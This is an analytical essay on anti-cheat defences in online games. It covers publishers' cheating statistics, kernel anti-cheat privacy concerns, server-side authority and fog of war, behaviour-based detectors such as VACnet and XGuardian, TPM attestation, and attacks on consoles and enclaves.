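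Collins and colleagues conclude that strong defences raise the attacker's cost. This is plausible, but the price customers pay for a cheat doesn't directly measure how many people cheat or how much the cheat's developer spends. Suppose better anti-cheat software raises the price from $20 to $100 a month and the number of customers falls from 1,000 to 300. The game company has removed 70% of those cheaters, but the seller's monthly revenue has risen from $20,000 to $30,000, which can pay for more work on the next version of the cheat. The study has no customer numbers for each game, so it can't show whether anything like this happens.

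Shop prices also measure only the cost of cheats that thousands of strangers can install on ordinary PCs. A skilled person who writes a cheat for private use doesn't need to make it easy to install, and an anti-cheat company may never get a copy to study. Higher prices are good evidence that a defence deters casual cheaters, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a skilled person who needs to succeed only once.

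### Publishers' own figures since 2025

The industry has published much more data since the study, especially about *Battlefield 6*, which Electronic Arts (EA) released in October 2025 with a kernel anti-cheat called Javelin. EA regularly publishes its own figures for the "match infection rate", the share of matches affected by at least one confirmed or suspected cheater.

In the post *Battlefield 6*, community manager EA_Leeuw put the rate at about 2% in the week after launch and reported that Javelin had blocked 2.39 million attempts to cheat. Co (2025) reported the same total on 28 November in *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anticheat Prevented More Than 2.39 Million Cheat Attempts*.

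EA's January update, *Battlefield 6* (2026), explains how the company calculates the rate. EA counts both players it has banned and players it only suspects, using evidence such as player reports and video clips. The figures for later months come from similar updates, with those for September taken from Kicevski (2026), *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*.

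| Month | Infection rate at month's end, as first published | Attempts blocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3.09% | 580,389 | EA |
| January 2026 | 3.60% | 384,918 | EA |
| April 2026 | 4.68% | 168,568 | EA |
| June 2026 | 6.59% | 226,592 | EA |
| September 2026 (new definition) | 3.41% | 439,945 | Kicevski |

The rate more than doubled between December and June, but it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from more cheating. EA attributed January's increase partly to better detection of six cheats designed to be inconspicuous. Better monitoring can therefore raise the rate even if cheating doesn't increase. EA also revises past figures as evidence comes in, and later lowered the end-of-December rate from 3.09% to 2.28%.

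In August EA found that players had also inflated the rate by reporting highly skilled opponents, especially in vehicles. One account had reported nearly everyone in every match it played. EA changed the calculation to exclude players who attract reports over a long period but trigger no other warning and repeatedly pass manual review. The rates before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

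PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* raises the question of how a company can count the cheaters it hasn't caught. EA says it often suspects people it can't yet prove are cheating. Counting those suspects is a reasonable way to make an estimate, but it misses cheaters who arouse no suspicion.

Even a low infection rate, the share of matches with at least one cheater, affects many players. If a match has 64 players and cheaters are spread among matches at random, a rate of 3.41% means that about one player in 1,800 is cheating. At that rate, someone who plays 20 matches has an even chance of encountering at least one cheater.

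The number of blocked attempts fell by 71% from December to April while the infection rate rose. The drop could mean that fewer people tried to cheat, that more cheaters got through, or that the same people made fewer attempts.

EA also counts the cheat products and communities that have run into trouble. In September, 107 of the 111 it was tracking had reported problems such as detections, failed features or downtime, or had taken their cheats offline. This count can overstate EA's success because it treats a cheat that was down for a day the same as one that disappeared. The remaining four may also be enough to supply the customers of the other 107.

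The company's accounts show how quickly each side responds to the other. EA_Rtas's May update, *Battlefield 6*, describes how EA held back new detections to release them together at the start of a season, and notes when cheat developers began to adapt. EA also said in June that it had infiltrated private cheat communities, so the monitor's makers can observe their opponents too. In August the infection rate fell from 4.64% to 2.89%, but it was back up to 3.24% six days later (Kicevski, *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%*, 2026).

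EA brought its Javelin anti-cheat software to *Apex Legends* in the autumn of 2026. In the first week, Javelin stopped 265,550 cheating attempts and banned 12,969 accounts (GamerHeadlines, *Apex Legends Javelin Anticheat Stops 265,550 Attempts*, 2026). By late November it was banning 51% more cheaters than the previous system (Kicevski, *Apex Legends' Javelin Anti-Cheat Bans 51% More Cheaters and Speeds Up Enforcement*, 2026). The increase could mean that Javelin misses fewer cheaters, that more players are cheating, or that more players are being banned by mistake.

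None of these figures gives the false-alarm rate, and a wrongly banned player can lose access to a game they paid for. EA says it doesn't ban anyone on the basis of player reports alone, and it has an appeals process. Gerke reports in *Battlefield 6*, an article on the German site Hardwareluxx, that a Brazilian player successfully challenged a permanent ban in court. One case is little evidence of how common wrongful bans are.

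### Cheating from a separate device

As anti-cheat software gained more control over the PC, some cheating moved to equipment outside it. Some devices sit between the controller and the game and adjust the player's input, for example to steady a weapon. Some displays can highlight characters or enlarge part of the picture. These cheats don't have to run as programs on the PC, where anti-cheat software could scan their memory. Collins and colleagues left such hardware out of their study, so the prices and uptimes they report don't show how much of the market the hardware has taken.

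EA bans several of these devices and says it is developing ways to detect them. Kicevski (2026) reports in *Battlefield 6 Anticheat Push Gets EA Cheat Content Removed From Cronus Zen* that EA also raised its concerns with Collective Minds, which makes two of the banned devices, and got cheat content for EA's games removed.

These bans also affect disabled players who use such equipment to make a game playable. EA allows and recommends the adaptive controllers made by Microsoft and Sony, but players who had set up a different device for their needs may still have to replace it.

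### Privacy, crashes and new security flaws

A program that can inspect everything on a PC can also collect a great deal of information about the PC's owner. Dorner and Klausner found that all four products they studied send information about the player's system to the company. Easy Anti-Cheat does so continuously, whether or not the player is suspected of cheating.

Researchers compared four anti-cheat products with rootkits, a kind of malware that gives an intruder access to a computer while hiding its own presence. They gave each product one point for each of seven criteria it met: evading other software, disguising its own code, starting with or before the operating system, allowing remote control, sending out information, manipulating network traffic, and being hard to remove. They called any program with at least four points rootkit-like. FACEIT Anti-Cheat, which protects a separate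 platform for competitive play, scored 5, Vanguard 4, BattlEye 3 and Easy Anti-Cheat 2.

The similarities are real, but the scores are crude. Flame, a rootkit found in the Middle East in 2012, also scored 5, but two of its points were for remote control and network manipulation, and FACEIT scored nothing for either. FACEIT got a point for being hard to remove mainly because Dorner and Klausner found no clear instructions for removing it completely. The companies publish little, so much of their evidence came from security researchers and cheat developers who had taken the products apart. The most important difference from rootkits is that players install anti-cheat software knowingly and can normally uninstall it.

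It is unclear how much players know about what they are agreeing to. Alangari and Alharbi summarise a legal analysis by Greidanus, who argues that European privacy law generally requires informed consent when an anti-cheat scans anything outside the game. Greidanus found that most game companies' policies described such scanning only vaguely. A company that explains its scans in detail also helps cheat developers, as it does when it explains its bans.

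A faulty kernel driver can crash the whole computer, while a fault in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program. In August 2026 EA traced a rise in game crashes to a conflict among its anti-cheat software, processor software and a preview version of Windows, and worked with Microsoft and Intel to fix it.

Players made more serious complaints when Riot extended Vanguard to *League of Legends*, and some said it had made their computers unusable. According to PC Gamer, Riot replied that it had not confirmed any case of Vanguard permanently disabling a machine. The company said that some players had changed their PC's start-up settings while turning on a security feature, and that older Windows installations then failed to start. If Riot is right, Vanguard's code wasn't at fault, but players who changed settings to run it still had to repair their computers.

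An anti-cheat driver is also a target for attackers. Riot can disable or uninstall Vanguard remotely if it discovers a serious flaw, which protects players as long as only Riot can do so. Dorner and Klausner warn that an attacker who took over this remote function could gain access to the kernel. A flaw in the driver could also make it useful to cheat developers, like the flawed drivers that anti-cheats now block. Riot pays outsiders who report such flaws.

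Some anti-cheat products have asked players to weaken other protections. FACEIT told players to turn off a Windows feature that guards the kernel's memory, because the feature interfered with the anti-cheat's monitoring. Turning it off made the PC easier for FACEIT to inspect but less secure against malware.

Critics have long argued that anti-cheat software doesn't need such deep access, as Windows Central notes in its report on Javelin. In June 2026 Riot partly addressed the objection to always-running software. Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard finally drops its controversial always-on requirement for anti-cheat* describes a new mode in which Vanguard starts with the game and stops when the player closes it. Windows now records driver activity while Vanguard is off, so Vanguard no longer has to start first to detect what has loaded.

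The new mode works only on PCs with recent Windows software and several security features switched on. PC Gamer's *You can finally turn Riot's Vanguard anti-cheat off* reports that about 35% of Riot's players already met these conditions. *Riot Games' Vanguard no longer starts on boot for supported PCs* (Noorali, 2026) reports that another 3% have hardware too old to qualify. That leaves about 62% who would have to change their settings or update Windows. For players who switch, Vanguard no longer runs while they work or browse, but it still runs in the kernel whenever they play.

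## Keeping decisions and data on the server

Anti-cheat software such as Vanguard protects code and data on a PC that the player controls. A game company can also reduce the amount of code and data that needs protection there by running the game on its own server and using the player's PC mainly to read the controls and draw the picture. With this approach, called server-side authority, the server holds the true state of the game and makes every important decision.

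### A player who runs too fast

In a client-authoritative game, the player's machine works out what happened and reports the result. AccelByte, which sells server technology to game studios, gives the example "I picked up 400 gold", which the server simply accepts. In a server-authoritative game, the client sends only what the player is trying to do, such as the keys pressed or the direction aimed.

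Suppose that characters run at 6 metres per second and the server updates the game 20 times a second. When a player holds down the forward key:

1. The client sends a message that the key is down.
2. The server checks its own records to see whether the character can move. It may be dead, stunned or facing a wall.
3. If nothing prevents the move, the server moves the character 0.3 metres, the distance it can run in a twentieth of a second.
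4. The server sends the new position to the player and to anyone else who should see it.

Suppose a cheater alters the client so that the character runs ten times as fast. In a client-authoritative game, the client would report a move of 3 metres and other players would see it. In this game, the client's message has no field for speed or position, so the server still moves the character 0.3 metres. The altered client can draw the character 3 metres ahead on the cheater's own screen, but other players see it and can shoot it at the server's position.

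A player who tries to spend gold they never earned fails for the same reason. The server looks up the balance in its own records, so editing the number on the PC changes only what the cheater sees.

Some servers save work by letting the client report the player's position and checking only that the move was possible. This is weaker because messages arrive unevenly over the internet, so the server has to accept speeds slightly above the limit. If it allows 10%, a cheater can run 10% too fast for the whole match.

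A cheater can reverse-engineer the client and learn to forge any message it sends. That doesn't help much, because the server applies the same rules to forged messages as to real ones. Imperva's *Fundamental Security Concepts and Best Practices Every Game Developer Should Know* therefore advises developers to treat the client's code as if it were open source. The code helps a cheater mainly when it reveals a limit that the developers enforced in the client but forgot to enforce on the server.

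Alangari and Alharbi describe a test by Lehtonen, who built a guessing game in which the client calculated the results of battles. A cheater could win by changing one message. After Lehtonen moved the calculation to the server, the same change had no effect. Lehtonen gave this approach 4 out of 4 for resistance to tampering, above the 3 for kernel drivers, but only 2 each for ease of implementation and low overhead. The test demonstrates the defence in a toy game, so it can't show how many rules the developers of a large game would forget to enforce on the server.

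The design also introduces a delay. In an example from Gambetta's *Fast-Paced Multiplayer (Part II)*, the player presses an arrow key and the character starts to move half a second later, after the message has gone to the server and back. Most fast games hide this delay with client-side prediction, in which the client shows the expected move at once and corrects it if the server's result differs. A cheater can falsify the prediction, but the server does not use it.

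Running every player's game on the server takes a lot of computing. *Server-Side Verification of Client Behavior in Online Games* (Bethea, Cochran and Reiter) proposed a check that needs less, which is to test whether an unaltered client could have sent the messages the server received. The method treats the player's unknown key presses as variables, works out what each message implies about them, and searches for values that fit the whole sequence. If there are none, someone has altered the client. *Toward Online Verification of Client Behavior in Distributed Applications* (Cochran and Reiter, 2013) made the method much faster, and in its best configuration it often kept pace with TetriNET, a game of falling blocks.

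A server can also check only a random sample, which makes the check an inspection game again. *SelectAudit* proposes this for past game states because recomputing hundreds of thousands of them would overload an audit server.

### Not sending the answer

Even if the server makes every decision, players can still cheat by reading information that it sends them. In many strategy games, a "fog of war" hides the parts of the map where a player has no units, and a cheat called a map hack removes it. In *OpenConflict* (2011), Bursztein, Hamburg and colleagues could remove the fog in all the popular games they tested, because each player's PC stored the entire state of the game and just didn't display the hidden part. Reading that data changes nothing in the game or its network traffic, so no other machine can detect it.

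Bursztein and colleagues call the solution straightforward when a central server runs the game, because the server can send each client only the information its player is allowed to have. But most fast strategy games at the time connected the players' machines directly, without a central server. The researchers designed a protocol for these games.

Suppose Alice's units can see certain cells of the map. Her PC should learn about Bob's units only in those cells, and Bob's PC should not learn which cells they are. For each cell v, both PCs can compute an element H(v) of an algebraic group. Bob's PC also picks a secret number k.

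1. Bob's machine encrypts the details of each of his units with a key derived from H(v)ᵏ, where v is the unit's cell, and sends Alice all the results.
2. For each cell she can see, Alice's machine picks a random number r and sends H(v)ʳ. This looks random to Bob, so it doesn't reveal the cell.
3. Bob's machine raises it to the power k and returns H(v)ʳᵏ.
4. Alice's machine removes r, which leaves H(v)ᵏ, and uses it to decrypt the details of any units in that cell.

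Bursztein and colleagues studied 1,000 recorded *StarCraft II* games between expert players to find out how fast the protocol had to be. At the peak of a typical game, each exchange took 22 milliseconds on one processor core. Standard cryptographic components would have needed about 750 milliseconds, but the researchers could use smaller keys because unit positions are worthless soon after the game.

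The protocol relies on Alice's client to query only the cells she can see. If she alters the client to query others, Bob can't tell, because the protocol hides her queries from him. Bursztein and colleagues suggested that the players' machines commit to a record of their actions during the game and that a central server check it afterward. They left the details to future work, and their design would again need a server that the players don't control.

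### What Valorant's server holds back

In a shooter, the equivalent of a map hack is a wallhack, which shows opponents through walls. Paul Chamberlain, the anti-cheat lead for *Valorant*, describes how Riot Games built a fog of war to stop wallhacks. The server doesn't send an opponent's position while they are out of sight, so a wallhack has nothing to display.

The hard part was deciding, many times a second, who could see whom. In Chamberlain's first version, the server drew a line from each player's viewpoint to the centre of every other character or object and stopped sending updates about it if something blocked the line. But an enemy's shoulder can be visible while the centre of the body is behind a wall, so enemies stayed invisible too long and then popped into view. Using ten lines instead of one still missed some cases. It also required up to about 450,000 lines a second, since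 a ten-player game needed more than 350 visibility checks per update and Riot wanted 128 updates a second. The checks took half the server's time, which would have cut the rate to 64 updates a second.

Riot solved this by dividing the map into small boxes and calculating in advance a table of which boxes are visible from one another. If any part of one box is visible from any part of another, the server treats everything in the two boxes as mutually visible. Table lookups are so fast that the whole system now takes less than 2% of the server's time.

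Other parts of the game needed changes too. If an enemy started defusing the bomb while hidden, the client never received the message, and a player who then came around the corner saw the enemy standing normally. Riot's engineers built a general way to update the client whenever something comes into view. Chamberlain says they could do so only because the work began early in development. A studio adding fog of war to a finished shooter might have to find and fix many such cases.

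The system still leaks some positions, partly on purpose. Dhinge, Sukum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Server-side Anti-cheat in FPS games for Aimbot detection using Deep learning* that if a message takes 50 milliseconds to go to the server and back, the client shows the game as it was 25 milliseconds ago. If the server waited until an enemy was visible before sending its position, the enemy would appear too late. Riot's server therefore looks ahead by a little more than the expected delay. With a look-ahead of 100 milliseconds, for example, the position of an enemy running at 5 metres per second would become readable half a metre before the enemy reached the corner.

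The generous boxes leak more positions, as does a rule that keeps a recently visible enemy "visible" for a moment. Riot can tighten these margins, but players on slow connections may then see enemies appear suddenly. Chamberlain claims only that the system drastically reduces how long positions are available, which is fair, since PC Gamer's *Valorant's war against cheaters escalates as aimbots and wallhacks appear* reported both kinds of cheat during the game's public test.

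### Legal moves made by a machine

An aimbot turns the player's view toward an enemy and fires. A skilled human can send exactly the same inputs, so the server can't reject them by rule. Withholding data doesn't help, because the enemy is already on the screen. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, by Pearce and Zhu, describes a neural network trained to play in a humanlike style from the screen image alone. The network was only about as good as the game's medium-difficulty computer players, but it shows that a machine can play using only the information every honest player needs.

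*XGuardian* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) describes aim-assist cheats, which include aimbots and wallhacks, as the most common kind in shooters. This fits the limits of server authority, which blocks impossible speeds and invented items much more easily than good aim.

The server has to analyse a player's behaviour over time to catch an aimbot. Valve, which makes *Counter-Strike*, built VACnet to do this. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* describes how it worked in 2018. For each shot, the server recorded how the player's aim moved from half a second before to a quarter of a second after, along with the weapon, the distance and the result. A model then took 140 shots as input and estimated how likely a human jury was to convict the player.

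In a system called Overwatch (unrelated to the game of that name), juries of experienced players watched recordings of suspects and voted on whether to convict. They convicted in 80 to 95% of the cases that VACnet submitted, but in only 15 to 30% of those that other players reported.

These figures measure the share of VACnet's alarms that jurors confirmed. They don't give its miss rate, and a system that reported only the most blatant cheaters would also have a high conviction rate. Valve acknowledged that subtle cheats were still hard to catch. McDonald (2018), the Valve programmer behind VACnet, said in the summary of a conference talk that certain types of cheat had fallen by a factor of one hundred, but the summary doesn't specify which types.

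McDonald explained VACnet's design to an audience that could include cheat developers. Edgegap's *Anti Cheat Deep Dive* recounts the reasoning: if cheaters change their behaviour to fool the model, jurors can still recognise the cheating, and Valve can train a new model on their verdicts in about six hours. This makes VACnet easier to renew than most monitors.

The argument depends on the jurors, though. If a cheat is subtle enough to fool them too, the next model will be trained to treat it as innocent behaviour. Cheaters did adapt to VACnet. According to McDonald, when Valve quietly extended it to a two-against-two mode, the conviction rate was 99% "for a while".

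A later version, VAC Live, can cancel a match as soon as it detects a cheater. This protects the other players, but it gives cheat developers the quick feedback that delayed bans are meant to deny them.

### How often behaviour analysis is wrong

Academic researchers have published more detailed error rates. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Identify As A Human Does*, tested a system called HAWK on recordings of 56,041 *Counter-Strike* players. It caught at most 84% of cheaters, including some the official systems had missed, and its overall accuracy was at most 80%.

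XGuardian, Zhang, Sun and Qian's next system, uses only the direction a player is looking during about a second and a half around each kill. In data on 5,486 players from a commercial gaming platform, it caught up to 90.7% of cheaters, with a reported false-positive rate of 4.1%. The platform's own anti-cheat caught 47.5%, with a false-positive rate of 10.1%.

Even 4.1% is high for a system that judges every match. If it is the chance of flagging an honest player in one match, and matches are independent, an honest player has a 57% chance of at least one false flag in 20 matches. But the figure may instead be the share of flags that are wrong. In several of the paper's comparisons, the false-positive rate is exactly 100% minus the precision, which is normally the share of flags that are correct. Both papers call for human reviewers to confirm a case before the company bans anyone.

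A less accurate detector can be the better choice if it makes fewer false accusations. Dhinge and colleagues compared a neural network that was 88.6% accurate with a simpler method that was 96.2% accurate. The simpler method wrongly flagged 2.68% of honest samples, while the network wrongly flagged 0.97%. The researchers preferred the network because a wrong accusation does more harm than a missed cheater.

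A poor player who cheats to imitate a very good one gains a great deal while staying within the range of honest play. Zhang, Sun and Qian therefore go too far when they argue that cheaters can't escape by imitating honest players because a perfect imitation would give them no advantage. HAWK partly addresses this by also checking for players whose aim is far better than their tactics and movement, but a cheater with good tactics would still be hard to tell from an expert.

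The researchers also tested XGuardian on 22 cheaters who resembled honest players on at least one measure of behaviour, and it caught 18. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 93%. None of the cheaters was known to be trying to evade XGuardian specifically, so the test is weak evidence of how well it would catch someone who has studied it. The researchers acknowledge that the system can't detect players who get no kills, or cheats that leave no trace in a player's aim, such as secretly sharing information with teammates.

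Mistakes can seriously harm players. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) explains that bans by Valve's anti-cheat system are permanent and very hard to overturn. Valve itself reversed some bans after finding that it had issued them by mistake in December 2025 and January 2026.

### When the whole program stays on the server

Many companies now sell software as a service, running the program on their own servers while customers use it through a browser. Someone who uses an online tax program receives a finished return but not the code that calculated it. The customer therefore has no complete copy to crack, and the company can check the subscription on a machine the customer doesn't control.

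Cloud gaming keeps a game's decisions and data on the server, and *Networked 3D Games* (Tarini, 2025) lists it among the standard client-server designs. The player sends button presses and receives video, but never receives the game's files or a list of enemy positions that a wallhack could read. A recording of the video, unlike a copy of a film, is no substitute for the original. However, an aimbot that works from the picture can still work on streamed video.

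Cloud gaming makes delay harder to hide. An ordinary client can show the player's own movement at once, but a cloud client has to wait for the server to send the next picture. If the round trip takes 60 milliseconds, the player's actions take at least 60 milliseconds to appear on the screen. When Google launched its Stadia service in 2019, reviewers disagreed about how much this mattered. Young's *Diecast #280* lists headlines ranging from "The input lag is horrendous" to "Playable, not perfect".

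The operator also has to pay for computing that the player's own machine would otherwise do. In cloud gaming this includes drawing the picture for every player. Behaviour analysis also takes a lot of computing. VACnet used about four minutes of processor time for each of 600,000 matches a day, which kept roughly 1,700 processors running constantly, and Valve bought twice that many to leave room for growth. Processing time can fall, though. HAWK took more than 400 seconds per match, while XGuardian takes less than ten.

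Customers come to depend on the operator. They can't play when the server or their connection is down, and they have no copy to keep if the company closes the service. Google shut Stadia down in January 2023, although it refunded the games people had bought there.

### Why it held up better, and what it depends on

When a check runs on the server instead of the player's PC, the cheater controls only the messages sent to it. Reading the client's code or running it repeatedly in private doesn't change what the server will accept. The client also can't reveal information that the server never sent. Cheaters who want to test the server have to do so where the operator can see it.

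Rules kept on the operator's own servers are also easier to repair, because the operator can correct them for everyone at once, which the makers of DVD players couldn't do.

Keeping decisions and data on the server protects only what the server can decide or withhold, so companies still use other defences. *VALORANT Anti-Cheat* describes how Riot Games first made the game resistant to cheating, with fog of war and server-controlled movement, and then added its Vanguard anti-cheat software to make the remaining cheats expensive to develop.

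This approach works only if the server is secure. An intruder who took control of it, or a dishonest employee with access, could read every player's position or change any record, which is far worse than one altered client. But the server is the operator's own machine, and the operator can defend it with ordinary tools such as access controls and logs that players can't edit.

The server's software also has to be correct. On 29 July 2026 Valve fixed "a bug that allowed malicious players to avoid being processed by VACnet", according to the patch note quoted in csdb.gg's *Is CS2 Anti-Cheat Better Than CS:GO's?*. The bug kept those players' matches from reaching the model, so they didn't need to fool it or obtain a copy of it. Valve did not say how long the bug had existed.

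## Attestation, or proving which software is running

Nobody outside Valve can see which software its servers run, so players learned about the VACnet bug from the company's own patch note. Game companies likewise can't see which software a player's PC runs. A company's anti-cheat program can report that it found no problems, but a cheater can alter the program to send the same report. Attestation replaces that report with a signed statement from trusted hardware about which software the machine has loaded.

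### Measuring a PC as it starts

On a PC, the trusted hardware is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that may be a separate part or sit inside the processor. It holds secret keys and a set of registers that software can't write to directly. Software can only "extend" a register. *TPMSpy* (2026), a paper on checking how computers use their TPMs, gives the rule, which in simplified notation is

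new = H(old ∥ m).

Here, old is the register's current value, m is a new measurement, and ∥ joins the two end to end. H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit fingerprint, and changing one letter of the input produces a completely different one.

A PC starts in stages. In measured boot, each stage measures the next one before running it:

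1. The register starts at zero.
2. A small piece of start-up code hashes the rest of the motherboard's firmware, extends the register with the result, and runs the firmware.
3. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, the program that starts Windows.
4. The boot loader does the same for the Windows kernel.

Suppose a cheater installs a boot loader that hides a cheat. The firmware measures the boot loader before running it, so the register already has an unusual value when the boot loader starts. The boot loader can extend the register again but can't restore an earlier value. To reach the normal value, it would have to find a measurement that produces it, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

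A game company's server can then check the PC remotely. It sends a fresh random number, and the TPM signs the register values together with that number to produce a quote. The PC returns the quote with a log of every measurement. The server checks the signature and the number, confirms that each measurement in the log matches a known good component, and recalculates the register values from the log to check that they match the signed ones.

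The log can come from untrusted software, because a false entry would lead to the wrong register value. The log also saves the server a lot of work. If players use 50 versions of the firmware, 20 boot loaders and 30 kernels, the server only has to recognise 100 components instead of 30,000 possible register values.

The random number stops a cheater from recording a good quote and sending it again later. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which proposes attestation for games on Linux, relies on it for this. The number helps only if the server checks it properly, and *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a gap in this check in one project's verification software.

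### What a valid quote proves

A valid quote proves that a genuine TPM recorded a particular series of measurements. If every boot stage correctly measured the next component before loading it, the machine loaded the components that match those measurements, not substitutes.

The quote can't show that the components are free of flaws. A kernel with a security hole has the same hash before and after someone discovers the hole. A cheater who exploits the hole after start-up doesn't change the register, because the register records what the machine loaded, not what happened to it later.

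Approved software can also receive false inputs. A household's electricity meter might run exactly the program that the utility installed while a cable carries some of the current around its sensor. The meter would then produce a valid quote even though its reading was too low. Similarly, a device that plugs into a PC and reads its memory can spy on a game without altering any measured program.

A fresh quote also doesn't always show which machine produced it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on secure internet connections that include attestation. A client could verify a legitimate server and still send its data to a different, compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected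 Meta's Private Processing, which handles some WhatsApp data.

Secure Boot blocks untrusted software instead of recording what runs, as measured boot does. The firmware has a list of trusted signers and refuses to run a boot loader that none of them has signed. This check happens entirely on the PC, so it proves nothing to anyone else. A game can query Windows for the Secure Boot setting, but an altered Windows can return a false result. A TPM quote can also cover the setting, which gives the game company better evidence than a report from Windows.

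### Consoles

Game consoles apply the idea behind Secure Boot more strictly. The manufacturer chooses all the hardware and normally allows only software it has signed. This makes consoles much harder to cheat on than PCs, but several well-known designs failed because of a single bad assumption.

Microsoft's first Xbox, from 2001, kept a secret start-up key in one of its chips, and its designers assumed that nobody would read the signals between chips. Andrew Huang, then at MIT, read them within months and recovered the key. Sony's PlayStation 3 relied on a signature scheme that needs a new random number for every signature. Sony reused the same number, and in 2010 hackers showed that this let anyone calculate the company's private signing key. Millions of consoles already accepted software signed with that key, so Sony had much the same problem as the makers of HDCP after their master key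 leaked.

In 2018 researchers found a flaw in the Nintendo Switch's start-up code. The code was permanently built into the chip, so Nintendo could fix the flaw in new consoles but not in those it had already sold.

The Xbox One, released in 2013, resisted piracy for about a decade. Its designers had planned for an attacker who owned the console and could open it. Microsoft also let owners run their own programs in a developer mode, which gave hobbyists one less reason to break the protection.

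### Requirements for PC games

PC game companies can't choose players' hardware, but they can block some configurations. Riot began requiring a TPM and Secure Boot for *Valorant* players on Windows 11 in 2021. Players of *Battlefield 6* and *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* faced similar requirements in 2025.

The best published figures come from the *Battlefield 6* open beta in August 2025. EA reported that Secure Boot adoption rose from 62.5% to 92.5%, and the share of matches unaffected by cheating rose from 93.1% to nearly 98%.

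Secure Boot does not account for the whole improvement. EA also removed tens of thousands of cheaters during the beta and added new detections as player reports came in. According to DSOGaming, EA's anti-cheat team said that Secure Boot would not prevent cheating by itself and was never meant to. The improvement also didn't last. By the end of June 2026, EA put the share of affected matches at 6.59%, close to where it had been at the start of the beta.

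*Call of Duty* introduced its checks in stages. In August 2025, Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) announced that the game would start using the TPM and Secure Boot without yet requiring them. The *Black Ops 7* beta that autumn required both, and from the launch on 14 November, Microsoft's servers would also verify the settings remotely. The September *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) calls this stricter than the local checks in other games, which is true in principle because a local check depends on software that the player may have altered.

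Call of Duty's *Ready for Launch* (2025) reports that nearly 99% of games in the beta were free of cheaters and that the median cheater was detected in under three matches. These results don't measure the effect of remote attestation, which didn't start until the launch. They are also weak evidence that the TPM and Secure Boot reduced cheating, because every beta player needed both and the company had also upgraded its other detection systems.

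People later claimed online that they could bypass the new protections. Techopedia reports that Activision, the publisher, replied that Microsoft had already fixed the vulnerability. In June 2026 Activision announced that players who failed attestation would go into separate matching pools (Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026)). This is milder than a ban, so it does less harm to players who fail attestation for an innocent reason, such as having an old PC. But honest players in those pools may meet more cheaters than before.

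All of these checks depend on the TPM keeping its keys safe. In August 2026, AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* disclosed flaws in the reference code behind the TPMs in many AMD processors. Someone with administrator rights, which every cheater has on their own PC, might be able to use them to get a false attestation key certified as genuine. AMD sent fixes to manufacturers between May and August, and owners then had to install them.

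### The motherboard that reported a protection it lacked

Some expensive cheats use a card that reads the PC's memory directly, without going through the processor or Windows. Modern PCs have a component called an IOMMU that controls which devices can access which parts of memory. Many motherboards offer a setting that is supposed to switch this protection on before Windows loads.

In December 2025 Riot revealed that on some motherboards the setting appeared to be on but the protection wasn't working during the first moments of start-up. Riot's Mohamed Al-Sharifi, known online as ItsGamerDoc, explains that a hardware cheat could use this gap to insert code and hide before Vanguard started. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) lists ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI as affected, six other companies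 as unaffected, and 14 more as unknown.

Measured boot wouldn't have revealed the flaw by itself. The faulty firmware was the manufacturer's official version, so its hash would have matched the list of known good values. Once someone found the flaw, though, attestation could help fix it, because a verifier can take the old version off the list and refuse machines that still run it.

Riot similarly began using Vanguard to block certain players from *Valorant* until they updated their firmware, and considered requiring the update for everyone in the highest ranks. Al-Sharifi says Riot may block a player it doesn't suspect of cheating, only because the PC is set up too much like those of cheaters who evade Vanguard. An honest player who is blocked then has to update the motherboard's firmware, which many people have never tried to do.

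Al-Sharifi also says the flaw would have defeated every existing defence against such memory-reading devices if it had gone unnoticed. Riot has an interest in presenting its discovery as important, and published no figures on how many cheaters used the flaw. However, CERT confirmed that the flaw exists, and the manufacturers released fixes.

### Enclaves

A TPM records what a machine has loaded but doesn't protect a program while it runs. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is meant to do both. The processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from accessing it. It can also sign a report identifying the program inside. Intel's SGX protects part of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the kind of simulated computer that cloud companies rent to customers.

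This seems to offer what copy protection and anti-cheat software have always lacked, a safe place on the opponent's computer. Alangari and Alharbi describe BlackMirror, which moved the positions and visibility calculations of *Quake II* into an SGX enclave on the player's PC. The enclave released only what the player was entitled to see, as a server-side fog of war does, and standard wallhacks stopped working. But game companies can't rely on this approach, because Intel has dropped SGX from its consumer processors. Intel also plans to drop it from its server processors after the Diamond Rapids generation and concentrate on TDX (Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*).

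Enclaves have failed repeatedly since 2018, when academic researchers published Foreshadow, an attack on SGX. Processors save time by starting work before they know whether it's needed or allowed, and Intel had assumed that this wouldn't expose an enclave's secrets. The researchers used Foreshadow to extract the keys that sign attestation reports, so they could make an ordinary program look like a protected one. Intel updated its processors' internal code and replaced the affected keys.

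Other attacks exploited the way a machine sets up its protections. In April 2026 a team at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP. AMD's security processor did not check that its memory requests reached the right destination during setup, and a malicious cloud operator could redirect them. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack needed only software, worked every time, and could forge attestation reports.

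AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) shows that the company released fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025, months before the disclosure. It also lists the minimum version number a customer should look for in an attestation report. A customer can therefore refuse any machine that lacks the fix, even if the cloud operator claims to have installed it.

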